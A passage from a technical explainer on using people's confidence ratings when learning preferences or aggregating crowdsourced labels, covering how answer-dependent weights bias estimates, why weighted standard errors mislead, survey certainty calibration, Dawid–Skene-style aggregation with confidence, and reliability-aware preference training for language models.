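| Average weight for A | Average weight for B | Estimated gap | Estimated share choosing A |
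|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.41 | 60.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 70.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.06 | 48.4% |

In the last row, the program concludes that the person prefers B. If A is the better option, the ranking flips whenever

w₋ / w₊ > p / (1 − p).

The ratio of the weights has to exceed 9 to reverse a 90% preference, 1.5 to reverse a 60% preference, and 1.22 to reverse a 55% preference. Under 2c − 1, an average confidence of 0.80 for B and 0.74 for A gives a ratio of 1.25, which is enough to reverse a 55% preference for A. Using c itself as the weight would give a ratio of only 1.08. The ratio is larger under 2c − 1 because subtracting 0.5 from both ratings increases the relative difference between them.

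The shift is hard to spot if it follows a feature of the options. Suppose someone is surer when they pick a familiar brand, with average weights of 0.8 when they choose familiar brands and 0.5 when they choose unfamiliar ones. Every comparison between the two kinds then shifts by 0.47 in favour of the familiar brand. The weighted data look like those of a person who values familiarity by an extra 0.47, so the model fits them well and a goodness-of-fit test would not detect the shift. A developer has to check whether, among pairs with similar estimated gaps, people give higher confidence ratings when they choose options with a particular feature.

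Ratings differ between answers in practice. Swärdh (2010), in *Is stated preference certainty individual-specific?*, asked 85 students whether they would pay for hypothetical traffic safety equipment. The most common certainty rating was 10 out of 10 among those who said yes and 9 among those who said no. If the average ratings differed by the same amount, using them as weights would shift the estimate by about 0.1, which would reverse only a very close preference.

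Dekker, Hess and Brouwer (2016), in *Decision uncertainty in multi-attribute stated preference studies*, found a clearer pattern in a Dutch survey about flood protection. Each of 224 people made ten choices between two new policies and the status quo, and rated their certainty after each one. The researchers analysed eight of the ten choices. Less certain people chose the status quo more often. Weighting by certainty would therefore give status quo choices less influence and make the new policies look more popular.

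### Honest ratings can exaggerate preferences

The weights can depend on the answer even if the person has no bias towards either option. In the ordered model from the last section, someone with a gap of 2 is sure in 93% of their answers for A but only 64% of their answers for B, because they feel sure of B only when the fluctuation is unusually large. If the program discards their unsure answers, the estimated gap rises from 2 to 2.38, and the predicted share of choices for A rises from 88% to 92%. A gap of 0.5 becomes 0.62, and a gap of 1 becomes 1.23.

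This bias never reverses a preference, because the better option always gets the higher average weight. It could be acceptable when a program only has to identify which of two vibrations someone prefers. But it would make the estimated probabilities overconfident, which matters if the program uses them, for example to decide when it has asked enough questions.

By the same arithmetic, weighting can also correct the estimate. Suppose someone tosses a coin for 30% of their answers, always reports doing so, and prefers A in 80% of the answers they think about. They choose A 71% of the time overall, so an unweighted model underestimates the gap at 0.90. Giving the coin tosses a weight of zero makes the average weight 0.79 for A and 0.48 for B. This adds 0.49 to the gap, bringing it to 1.39, the correct value for an 80% preference.

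Unequal average weights do not prove that weighting has made the estimate worse. The resulting shift corrects an error if the low-confidence answers were random, and introduces one if they were ordinary answers about closely matched options. Dekker and colleagues' survey could be an example of either. They interpret the link between uncertainty and choosing the status quo as a mental shortcut, in which people who find a choice hard stick with what they know. If so, some votes for the status quo say little about preferences and should get less weight. But people might also be less sure because they only mildly prefer the status quo, in which case weighting would understate a real preference.

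### Weights that depend only on the pair

If the answers for A and the answers for B in a pair have the same average weight, w₊ / w₋ is 1 and the shift disappears. A low weight then makes the whole pair count for less without changing the balance between A and B. If the model is correctly specified, meaning its utilities can reproduce the true gap for every pair, the estimates still converge on the right values.

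Few real models are correctly specified, and then the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong. Suppose a program assumes that each extra step in the strength of a vibration adds the same amount of utility, b. In fact the person likes medium vibrations best. They choose medium over weak 90% of the time, but strong over medium only 40% of the time. No single value of b can fit both results. With equal numbers of answers about the two pairs, the fitted σ(b) is the weighted average of the two shares:

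| | Medium over weak | Strong over medium |
|---|---|---|
| True share choosing the stronger vibration | 90% | 40% |
| Fitted with equal weights | 65% | 65% |
| Fitted with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 80% |

If the person is perfectly calibrated and rates the pairs 0.90 and 0.60, the formula 2c − 1 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. These weights improve the fit for the easy pair but worsen it for the close one. The weighted and unweighted versions would both wrongly recommend the strong vibration, but the weighted one would predict that the person prefers it to medium 80% of the time.

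*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* described the fitted model as the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's choices. Weighting changes what counts as closest. This is acceptable for avoiding obvious mistakes, such as recommending a vibration the person hates, but a poor choice for finding the best of several good options, because most comparisons between those will be close. A better solution is to let the model give each step its own value, so that either set of weights leads to the right answer.

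### Counting the gap twice

People tend to be surer when one option is much better than the other, as in the surveys that Regier and colleagues reviewed. Dekker and colleagues found that people were less certain when the available policies were closer in estimated appeal. The logistic curve already makes answers more consistent as the gap between options grows, so a program that also treats confident answers as less noisy can count the same gap twice.

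The confidence-dependent scale, which models a choice of A as having probability σ(β(c)Δ), shows how serious this can be. Suppose a person follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and is equally careful in every comparison. They are also perfectly calibrated, so that they rate every answer about a pair at c = σ(Δ), the probability of choosing the better option. If the program sets β = 2c − 1 and fits each pair separately, it gets these results:

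| True gap | Stated confidence | β | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 3.3 |

The fitted gap is Δ / β, and for small gaps β is about Δ / 2, so every close pair gets a fitted gap of about 2. A slight preference and one five times as large then look almost the same. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user was close to this case, because its confidence was proportional to the true gap and their model treated less confident answers as noisier. But their Gaussian process shares information between similar vibrations and starts from a prior, which should limit the distortion.

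Estimating β(c) from the data avoids the worst of this bias but makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a model assigns a gap of 1 to every pair in a set because it lacks the information to distinguish them, but the true gap is 0.2 for half the pairs and 1.8 for the rest. If people say "unsure" about the first half and "sure" about the second, the fitted scale will be 0.2 for unsure answers and 1.8 for sure ones. People will then appear nine times as noisy when they feel unsure, even though the noise was the same throughout and the ratings only identified the easy pairs.

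Fitting a separate scale for each confidence rating can go wrong even when every gap is known exactly. For the person in the ordered model with a gap of 2, the fitted scale would be 1.19 for sure answers and 0.19 for unsure ones, even though the noise in their feelings has the same distribution in every comparison. The rating and the choice come from the same momentary feeling, so sorting the answers by rating also sorts them by the noise in that feeling.

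This changes how to interpret surveys in which more certain choices were less noisy. *Handling respondent uncertainty in choice experiments* (Lundhede, Olsen and colleagues, 2009) found less unexplained variation as certainty increased in two surveys about the environment. Certain respondents may have answered more carefully, but the model's estimates of some utility gaps may also have been wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show each person the same pairs repeatedly and compare that person's sure and unsure answers to each pair.

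### The cost in precision

Weighting has a cost even when it introduces no bias. If the weights are unrelated to the answers, the weighted share of votes for A is right on average, but its variance is p(1 − p) × Σw² / (Σw)². With n equally weighted answers, it would be p(1 − p) / n. The weighted answers are therefore worth only

(Σw)² / Σw²

equally weighted ones. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. With Ana's ratings from earlier, half of her 100 answers get a weight of 0.2 and half get 0.8. The weights add up to 50 and their squares add up to 34, so the effective sample size is 2,500 / 34, or about 74. Discarding her unsure answers would leave 50.

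The formula assumes that all the answers are equally informative. If Ana's low-rated answers are noisier than the others, down-weighting them loses less than 26 answers' worth of information and may even gain some. If the low ratings only reflect moods or habits, down-weighting loses the full 26 answers' worth.

When weights hardly vary, weighting loses little precision but also has little effect on the estimates. In *Can you ever be certain?*, Beck, Fifer and Rose (2016) used certainty ratings from 1 to 10 as weights in a survey of Sydney drivers. The ratings averaged 7.41 with a standard deviation of 1.90, which gives an effective sample size of about 94% of the actual one. The weighted and unweighted models produced almost the same estimates.

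### Why the usual error bars are wrong

Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies the whole log-likelihood by ten. Its peak stays in the same place, so the estimates don't change, but it curves ten times as sharply there. Standard software calculates standard errors from that curvature, so the reported standard errors fall by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, without any new data.

Suppose someone with Ana's mix of ratings gives 100 answers about one pair, 60% of them for A at each level of confidence:

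| Weights for unsure and sure answers | Estimated gap | Reported standard error | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The second and third rows record the same opinion about the answers' relative value, but the reported error is too large in one and far too small in the other.

This happened with real data in Beck and colleagues' study. The log-likelihood of their weighted model was about 7.4 times that of the unweighted one, which matches the average rating. The t-ratios (each estimate divided by its standard error) rose by a factor of about 2.7, the square root of 7.4, even though both models used the same 1,824 choices. The t-ratio for speeding went from 2.55, which is moderately strong evidence of an effect, to 7.17, which would normally be overwhelming. If the drivers had rated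 their certainty from 10 to 100 instead, the t-ratios would have roughly tripled again.

Bayesian methods have the same problem. They combine a prior with the probability of each answer to get a posterior, which describes the program's estimate and its uncertainty. A loss weight raises an answer's probability to the power w. With w = 7, one answer counts as seven independent ones, so the posterior understates the uncertainty. With w = 0.5, the two possible answers for a tied pair each get a "probability" of √0.5, or 0.71, and these add up to 1.41. No model of a person could produce those numbers, so the posterior no longer has its usual meaning. The ordered model, the flip model and the confidence-dependent scale avoid this problem because their probabilities add up to 1, but their posteriors can still be wrong if their assumptions are wrong.

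When the weights don't depend on the answers, the developer can fix the scale by multiplying every weight by Σw / Σw². In the example, this turns 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.29 and 1.18. The new weights add up to 74, the effective sample size, and the reported standard error becomes 0.24. A more general method, which statisticians call a sandwich estimator, calculates the standard error from how much the individual pushes vary. If each person gives many answers, those answers are not independent, so the developer should treat the person as the unit, for instance by repeatedly drawing a random sample of people and refitting the model.

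None of these corrections removes the shift that arises when the weights differ by answer. In the earlier case, 60% of answers are for A, but the weights are 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B. With 1,000 answers, a correctly calculated 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.19 to 0.06, which excludes the true gap of 0.41.

### How survey economists adjusted unsure answers

Survey economists have more experience with this problem than preference-learning researchers because they have tried to correct hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do. *Using respondent uncertainty to mitigate hypothetical bias in a stated choice experiment* (Ready, Champ and Lawton, 2010) found that people's hypothetical choices implied they would pay three times as much for a public good, an animal protection programme, as their real choices did. The bias was related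 to how certain respondents were, and the recoding mentioned earlier largely removed it.

Economists call this adjustment "certainty calibration", a different sense of calibration from matching stated confidence to observed reliability. Researchers usually choose a certainty threshold and either change the yeses below it to noes or delete them. This is an extreme form of weighting that depends on the answer. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would pay, and 30 of those 60 are unsure. Deleting the 30 unsure yeses lowers the share willing to pay from 60% to 43%, and changing them to noes lowers it to 30%. Swärdh points out that adjusting only the yeses necessarily lowers estimated willingness to pay.

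A calibrated estimate that is closer to real payments is weaker evidence for the confidence ratings than it appears, because if the hypothetical figure is too high, deleting yeses at random would also lower it. Researchers have used thresholds from 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale, with no agreed rule for choosing one. When they have real payments to compare against, they can usually find a threshold that gives roughly the right average. A stricter test would fix the threshold in advance, or check whether the people who gave unsure yeses were the ones who later refused to pay.

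Such adjustments have had mixed results in other choice experiments. Lundhede and colleagues tried three ways of recoding unsure answers. Some appeared to reduce noise in the data, but they generally had no significant effect on estimated willingness to pay and tended to increase its standard errors. Letting the scale depend on certainty did not improve the model's performance much, though the researchers considered it a more sensible way to use the ratings.

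In *Consistently inconsistent*, a study of car choice, Beck, Rose and Hensher (2013) concluded that there was no theoretical framework for applying certainty ratings. An earlier version of the paper reports that the estimates differed substantially depending on the method. According to Regier and colleagues, recoding and reweighting both substantially lowered estimated willingness to pay in that study, but there were no real purchases against which to check the lower figures.

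### A test with real driving

The Sydney study measured real behaviour, which most surveys do not. Beck and colleagues tracked drivers by GPS for five weeks and then offered them a hypothetical insurance scheme that charged by the kilometre, with higher rates for speeding and driving at night. About half of the 148 drivers first answered survey questions about whether they would change how they drove, and rated from 1 to 10 how certain they were that they would make the same choice in real life. The researchers then introduced the charges for five weeks. Drivers were given AU$300 each on average and could keep whatever was left after the charges.

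Using the survey answers, the researchers predicted how likely each driver was to behave as they later did. They counted a driver as biased if the model gave the actual behaviour a probability below 50%:

| Treatment of certainty | Share of drivers whose behaviour the model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 18% |
| Use the rating as a loss weight | 20% |
| Change choices rated below 9 to "no change" | More than half |
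| Model choice and certainty together | Clearly below 18% |

Recoding failed because it assumed that drivers who were unsure about changing would not change at all. It raised the share of "no change" answers from 27% to 63%. In the original data, drivers on average leaned towards changing their driving for all three kinds of trip, even after allowing for distances and charges. After recoding, the model estimated that they leaned against changing for all three. Beck and colleagues suggest that many unsure drivers did change their habits, but by less than they had said.

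The Dutch flood survey gives another reason to distrust this kind of recoding. Uncertain people already chose the status quo more often, so recoding their other choices as the status quo would exaggerate that tendency. When the choice is between two unfamiliar vibrations, neither option is a status quo, and a program can only guess what an unsure person would otherwise have chosen.

The failure of the loss weight is weaker evidence. The ratings varied so little that the weighted model was almost the same as the unweighted one, and the difference between 18% and 20% is only one or two drivers. A rule such as 2c − 1, which spreads the weights further apart, could have had a larger effect in either direction.

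### The endogeneity objection

Economists have a general objection to using certainty ratings as inputs to a choice model, which is that the ratings are endogenous. An input is endogenous if it is related to the noise, the part of the choice that the model doesn't explain. This noise includes passing moods, slips, and anything about the options that the model leaves out. Standard models assume that their inputs are unrelated to it. Certainty ratings break this assumption because the noise that tips a person towards A can also make them feel surer of A.

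In the ordered model, for example, the rating partly reflects the noise, ε, so a program that takes the rating as given when modelling the choice also includes some of that noise. This caused the exaggerated gap of 2.38 in the earlier example. Dekker and colleagues add that ratings measure people's uncertainty imperfectly, which creates a separate error.

One standard remedy is an instrumental variable. The program replaces the rating with a prediction of it, based on facts that should be unrelated to the noise in any one choice. Dekker and colleagues predicted uncertainty from variables such as the respondent's sex, how credible they found the policies, and how far they had got through the survey. The raw ratings had shown a clear link between uncertainty and noisier choices, but this link disappeared with the predicted ratings. The researchers think the prediction was too crude because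 it left out unmeasured, lasting differences between people.

Uggeldahl, Jacobsen and colleagues (2016), in *Choice certainty in Discrete Choice Experiments*, looked for an observable proxy for certainty. They found that eye movements improved their choice model only slightly, if at all, and that response time was a better proxy. Timing an answer takes no extra effort and doesn't interrupt the person. But people also tend to take longer when they like two options about equally, so a program that down-weights slow answers can still count the gap in preference twice.

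### Modelling the choice and the rating together

A more thorough reply to the objection is to model certainty as an outcome instead of using it as an input. Rose, Beck and Hensher (2015), in *The joint estimation of respondent-reported certainty and acceptability with choice*, proposed the method that did best in the Sydney study. The drivers chose between no change and two new driving patterns. The joint model splits each of these three options into a certain answer (a rating of at least 9) and an uncertain one, giving six possible answers, and estimates separate preferences for certain and uncertain answers. In Sydney, the coefficient on the charge was about 2.6 times as large for certain answers as for uncertain ones.

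The joint model got the behaviour of fewer drivers wrong than the model without ratings, and almost halved the number classed as biased on a second measure based on willingness to pay. But the researchers tried several cut-offs and chose 9 because it gave the lowest bias on these same drivers. The joint model also has about twice as many preference parameters as the basic one, which makes it easier to fit to the data. It needs a test on new drivers with the cut-off fixed beforehand.

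Dekker and colleagues built a different joint model, in which hidden uncertainty affects both the choice and the rating. It depends on the person, on how hard the choice is, and on chance. Greater uncertainty can make the choice noisier, push the person towards the status quo, or both. The model treats the rating as a banded measure of the same hidden quantity, much as the ordered model cuts a feeling into bands. With this approach, the researchers could ask whether the endogeneity problem had made a practical difference to their results. These were the typical amounts that households would pay per year:

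| Model | Lower flood probability, per step | One more percentage point of compensation | One more hour to evacuate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | €7.08 | €0.71 | €1.90 |
| Ratings as an input | €7.85 | €0.76 | €1.91 |
| Joint model | €7.68 | €0.74 | €1.87 |

The theoretically faulty model and the joint model gave almost the same results, and both differed from the model without ratings by well under the margin of error. Dekker and colleagues still prefer the joint model in principle, and it also helps explain who is uncertain and why.

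Part of the agreement may come from the measure itself. Willingness to pay is the value of a benefit divided by the value of money, so if a faulty use of the ratings stretches all the estimated utilities by the same factor, the factor cancels. Preference learners aren't always protected in this way, because stretching the utilities changes the predicted probability of choosing each of two vibrations, even though it doesn't change how they rank. A weight that depends on the answer can change the ranking too.

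In *Accounting for respondent's preference uncertainty in choice experiments*, Dave, Toner and Chen (2023) also kept every answer without recoding any. They asked residents of Lisbon to choose between flats with different views, sunlight, traffic noise and charges. In one version, people answered on a scale from "definitely A" to "definitely B", with "uncertain" in the middle, and the model treated each point on the scale as a separate outcome. This preserves the information in an unsure answer, but the researchers list several possible causes of uncertainty, including a small difference in utility and a person's difficulty with the question. A joint model still needs an assumption about which of these caused the uncertainty.

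Scarpa, Bazzani and colleagues (2020), in *Resolvable and near-epistemic uncertainty in stated preference for olive oil*, are sceptical of the more elaborate joint models because, they argue, combining several statistical models requires complex assumptions and makes the results less credible. That criticism applies more strongly to Dekker and colleagues' model, which has a hidden variable and person-level effects, than to an ordered model that adds only a few cut-points to Bradley–Terry.

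Scarpa and colleagues asked more than a thousand people in Germany to choose between bottles of olive oil and then state the probability, from 51% upwards, that they would make the same choice in a shop. Their estimates of what people would pay for individual features changed little when they removed the answers close to 50–50. A developer can run the same check on any preference dataset by fitting the model with and without the unsure answers. If the top-ranked options stay the same, the choice of weights matters little. If they change, the developer can then compare the average confidence ratings for the two possible answers on the affected pairs, since a large difference would explain the change.

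## People who use the confidence scale differently

In the earlier table of three imaginary people, Ana was right on 90% of the answers she rated 0.90, while Ben was right on only 60% of the answers he rated 0.90. This difference often causes little trouble for a program that learns only Ben's tastes, because it mainly compares his ratings with each other. A program that pools answers from many people also has to compare Ben's ratings with Ana's, even though a 0.90 from Ben is less reliable than a 0.90 from Ana.

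### How much one vote should count

The arithmetic is simplest when a question has a correct answer, such as which of two chatbot responses contains a factual error. Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, that an annotator is right with a known probability p, and that annotators make mistakes independently. A vote for A is then p / (1 − p) times as likely if A is correct as if B is. At p = 0.8, each vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 4, and each vote for B divides them by 4.

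Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds or subtracts

log(p / (1 − p)).

This log-odds weight is 0 for a guess, 0.41 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at 0.7, 1.39 at 0.8, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99. The total gives the probability that A is correct, not how much better A is.

The log-odds weight is roughly proportional to 2c − 1 when the confidence c is close to 0.5, but it grows much faster near the top of the scale. Raising c from 0.90 to 0.99 increases 2c − 1 from 0.80 to 0.98 but more than doubles the log-odds. The log-odds weight is the best possible if the probabilities are right, but it magnifies the errors of people who overuse the top of the scale.

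### One overconfident vote against two cautious ones

Suppose Ben votes for A with a confidence of 0.90. Dana and Eli each vote for B with a confidence of 0.70, but they are cautious, and their answers at that rating are right 80% of the time.

| Annotator | Vote | Stated confidence | Weight as stated | True reliability | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | A | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
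| Dana | B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Eli | B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

If the program takes the ratings literally, Ben's vote for A outweighs the other two votes for B by 2.20 to 1.69, and the program estimates a 62% chance that A is correct. With the corrected weights, B wins by 2.77 to 0.41, and the estimated chance that B is correct is 91%. A plain majority vote would also have chosen B, so using the uncorrected ratings was worse here than ignoring them.

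An answer that Ben rates 0.99 does more damage because, taken literally, it outweighs five votes at 0.70. A rating of 1 has infinite weight, so a single certain annotator would overrule everyone else. Such extreme ratings can be common. *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers’ Self-reported Confidence Scores* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) mentions a test in which people had to give probabilities for their answers and put down 0% or 100% in more than 60% of cases.

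To correct Ben's ratings, a developer can include some questions with known answers and count how often he is right at each rating. If he uses many different ratings, two numbers can describe his habits:

log(r / (1 − r)) = a + b · log(c / (1 − c)),

where c is his stated confidence and r is his true reliability. For Ben, a is −1.24 and b is 0.75, which together turn 0.90 into 0.60 and 0.99 into 0.90. The formula also covers ratings nobody has tested, so that a 0.95 from Ben would become 0.72. When the question is one of taste and has no known answer, the developer has to estimate r by repeating questions.

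Even perfectly corrected weights are only right if people make mistakes independently. If Dana and Eli both tend to believe fluent writing, they will often be wrong together, so their two votes combined should get less than twice the weight of one.

### Estimating everyone's habits without an answer key

Known answers are expensive to obtain, and Oyama and colleagues showed how to work without them. They built on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the correct answers and each worker's error rates at the same time.

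In a yes-or-no task, every question has a hidden true label, 0 or 1. The method describes each worker by α₁, the probability that they answer 1 when the true label is 1, and α₀, the probability that they answer 1 when it is 0. A perfect worker has α₁ = 1 and α₀ = 0. A worker who always answers 1 has α₁ = α₀ = 1, and their answers provide no information about the true labels.

Oyama and colleagues added four numbers per worker to describe how that worker reports confidence, which they simplified to "high" or "low". Each number is the probability that the worker reports high confidence, given a particular combination of true label and answer. For example, β₁₁ applies when the worker correctly answers 1, and β₀₁ when the worker wrongly answers 1. An overconfident worker has high values for both.

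How much a confidence rating changes a vote's weight depends on the ratio between how often the worker gives that rating when right and how often when wrong, so nobody has to decide in advance how much weight "high" should add. Suppose two workers are both right 70% of the time, which gives a vote from either a log-odds weight of 0.85. The first reports high confidence in 90% of their right answers and 90% of their wrong ones, so their ratings don't change the weight. The second reports it in 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3. High confidence from this worker adds log 3, or 1.10, which raises the weight to 1.95 and the chance of being right to 88%. Low confidence cuts the chance to 54%.

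Estimating these numbers would be easy if the true labels were known, and estimating the labels would be easy if the numbers were known. The program therefore alternates between the two, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM):

1. Begin with a rough probability for each label, such as the share of workers who answered 1.
2. Work out each worker's α and β by counting, with each question counted in proportion to the probability of its label. Suppose someone answered 1 to three questions whose labels are 1 with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and reported high confidence in the first two. Their β₁₁ is (0.9 + 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.85, and their β₀₁ is (0.1 + 0.2) / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.30.
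3. Recompute the probability of each label from all the answers and ratings, using the new α and β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Oyama and colleagues also gave each question its own prior, which they suggest estimating from the share of workers who answered 1. This uses every vote twice, once in the prior and once as evidence, so it pulls the result somewhat towards the majority.

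They tested two versions, one with separate β values for each worker and one with the same four values for all workers. In the first experiment, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose between two names for each of ten bird pictures and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Workers with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.455), but many were clearly overconfident or underconfident.

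The researchers then split the workers into groups to test each method with fewer votes. With 50 workers per picture, a simple majority was as accurate as any of the models. With five or ten, both confidence models beat the majority vote and the original Dawid–Skene method, and with five, the version with separate β values was by far the most accurate. This is surprising because that version had to estimate six numbers for each worker from ten answers. The experiment also used only ten pictures, so the result needs repeating.

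In the second experiment, 42 workers on a Japanese crowdsourcing site answered 120 general-knowledge questions. With ten answers per question, the majority vote again did as well as the confidence models. With about five answers, the shared version was the most accurate, followed by the version with separate values. Oyama and colleagues suggest that these workers differed less in how they used the scale, since the standard deviation of their average confidence was 0.16, compared with 0.22 for the bird pictures.

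This explanation is doubtful because of how the researchers prepared the ratings. They called a rating "high" if it was above that worker's own median and "low" if it was below. For most workers, about half the ratings therefore counted as high, however boastful or modest the worker was. The split removed most of the difference in average confidence before the models saw the data. The separate β values could still capture how well each worker's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Developers can remove most of the difference in average confidence the same way, with one line of code that compares each rating with the person's own median.

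### Tastes without a true label

Baba (2018), in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, reviews this family of methods, including the one she developed with Oyama, and concludes that they implicitly assume reliable workers agree on the correct answer. This assumption suits questions with one correct answer, such as the name of a bird, but the methods are not designed for questions with several. She also notes that most of them judge workers' reliability by their agreement with the majority, so they often fail when most workers are wrong.

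With preferences, people can lose influence or, worse, have their votes counted against the option they chose. Suppose five people compare strong vibrations with weak ones. Three always choose the strong one and two always choose the weak one. The Dawid–Skene method will treat "strong" as the true answer and estimate that the other two people are wrong almost every time. At a reliability of 0.1, the log-odds weight is −2.20, so the program would count a vote for the weak vibration as substantial evidence for the strong one.

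A developer can keep the part of the method that describes confidence reports without using the shared label, by giving each person their own utilities and estimating only how that person uses the scale, for example with personal cut-points in the ordered model. Someone who rarely says "sure" would have a high cut-point for it, so their "sure" would indicate a larger utility gap than one from someone who says it often. This approach needs a fair number of answers from each person.

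### People who have given few answers

Four test questions are too few to set an annotator's weight directly from their accuracy. If a new annotator answers four questions with a confidence of 0.90 and gets all four right, their measured reliability at that rating is 100%, and their next vote at that rating gets infinite weight. If they get only one right, that vote gets a negative weight.

Partial pooling combines the person's own record with the group's. If a person has k right answers out of n, and the group is right in a share g of answers with that rating, the estimate is

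(k + m · g) / (n + m).

The number m says how many answers' worth of evidence the group's record counts for. With g = 0.75 and m = 20, the results are:

| Person's record | Reliability from own record | Reliability with partial pooling | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 right out of 4 | 100% | 79% | 1.34 |
| 1 right out of 4 | 25% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 120 right out of 200 | 60% | 61% | 0.46 |

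The estimate of how a newcomer uses the confidence scale starts near the group average and moves away from it as they answer more questions. By the time someone has given 200 answers, the estimate depends almost entirely on their own answers.

The right value of m depends on how much people differ. If their true reliabilities have a standard deviation of s, then m = g(1 − g) / s² − 1. A standard deviation of about 9.4 percentage points gives the value of 20 used here. If people were all alike, m would be infinite and everyone would get the group's rate, as in Oyama and colleagues' shared version. Their version with separate values sets m to zero. Each version won one experiment, which is a reason to estimate an intermediate value of m from the data.

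### Ratings when people can skip

Li and Varshney (2017) argue in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* that if workers can skip questions they cannot answer, also asking for confidence ratings brings no benefit and sometimes does harm.

One example is people transcribing speech in a language they do not know. An Italian speaker cannot hear whether a "k" has a puff of air after it, because Italian does not use that distinction, but can easily tell "k" from "g". A Bengali speaker can hear both differences. The Italian speaker should skip the question about the puff of air rather than guess.

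In Li and Varshney's model, each worker answers or skips a series of yes-or-no questions, which together identify the right category for an object. Workers who answer also choose one of a few confidence levels. The program gives each worker a single weight, chosen so that the correct category gets as much weight as possible on average while the total stays fixed. This weight depends on how many questions the worker answered and on the crowd's average accuracy, but not on the worker's own confidence ratings. Ratings can only help to estimate the crowd's average accuracy, and in simulations, test questions with known answers gave better estimates.

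Li and Varshney assume that workers know their own chance of being right and report it honestly, with the only error coming from rounding it to a few levels. This favours the ratings, so it is odd that they turn out to be useless. The reason is the weighting rule, which Li and Varshney derive by replacing a quantity that depends on the individual worker with a fixed value that depends on the crowd. They acknowledge that if the program knew each worker's accuracy exactly, the best weights would be the log-odds, a rule they credit to Chair and Varshney's 1986 work on combining sensors.

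Rounding alone cannot destroy so much information. Suppose there are four confidence levels between 0.5 and 1. One worker votes for A at the top level (0.875 to 1), and two vote for B at the bottom level (0.5 to 0.625). The vote for A has a log-odds weight of at least 1.95, while the two votes for B have a combined weight of at most 1.02. A is more likely to be correct whatever the workers' exact confidence within those levels, but a rule that ignores the ratings would choose B. The paper therefore shows only that ratings add nothing to one particular rule. Its advice to offer a skip option is sounder, since skipping removes many guesses, though for personal tastes the number of questions someone answers doesn't indicate how well they know their own preferences.

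Yasmin, Grassel and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Image Classification Capabilities of Crowdsourcing-Based Methods through Expanded Input Elicitation*, report a benefit with real people. Their participants searched cluttered pictures for a target shape, such as a bat, said whether it was there, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers removed 45 of the 251 participants for rushing or for giving the same answer every time. They then compared simple voting with four kinds of machine-learning classifier, each of which learned to combine the votes from examples:

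| Method | Set A (64 pictures) | Set B (72 pictures) | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73% | 69% | 71% |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 70% | 72% | 71% |
| Classifiers using votes only | 86–89% | 72–76% | 82–84% |
| Classifiers using votes and confidence | 81–86% | 80–82% | 80–81% |

Adding confidence made the classifiers 5 to 10 points more accurate in Set B, where the pictures varied more in difficulty. That is a difference of four to seven pictures. In Set A and in the combined data, adding confidence made every classifier slightly less accurate. The abstract's claim that confidence ratings can produce more accurate classifications is therefore true only of Set B.

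How Yasmin and colleagues used the ratings probably explains some of the pattern. The weighted vote used people's raw ratings, which have all the problems of Ben's 0.90. For the classifiers, they stretched each person's ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 100. This puts everyone on the same range but does not make the ratings accurate, and if someone only used ratings of 80 and 81, it turns that trivial difference into the largest one possible. The classifiers also received separate averages for people who said "present" and people who said "absent", which is useful because someone who has found the bat has good reason to be sure, while someone who has not may have missed it. Participants could not skip pictures, so the experiment does not test what ratings add to a skip option.

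### Inferring reliability instead of asking

Several recent methods for training language models estimate how reliable people are without asking them. *Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (2025), by Cao, Xu and colleagues, whose method is also known as RE-PO, starts from the flip model described earlier but uses one reliability η for each annotator instead of a confidence rating for each answer. The program first calculates how likely each recorded preference is to be correct from the language model's current estimate and the annotator's η. If η is 0.9 and the model gives the chosen response a 0.2 probability of being the better one, the label has a 69% chance of being correct. If the model's probability is 0.05, that chance falls to 32%, and training then favours the response the annotator rejected. The program then sets η to the average of these chances over the annotator's labels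 and repeats the cycle.

The method improved all four training algorithms that Cao and colleagues tried it with. With DPO and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. But the datasets did not record who had supplied each label, so the researchers treated all the labels as the work of one annotator, and the gain cannot have come from distinguishing reliable annotators from unreliable ones. The size of the gain also depended on the starting value of η. Starting at 0.9 gave the 35.5% result, while three other values gave between 30.9% and 31.4%. In a separate test with one or two simulated annotators, whose labels the researchers had corrupted at random, the estimates of η tracked the true rates closely.

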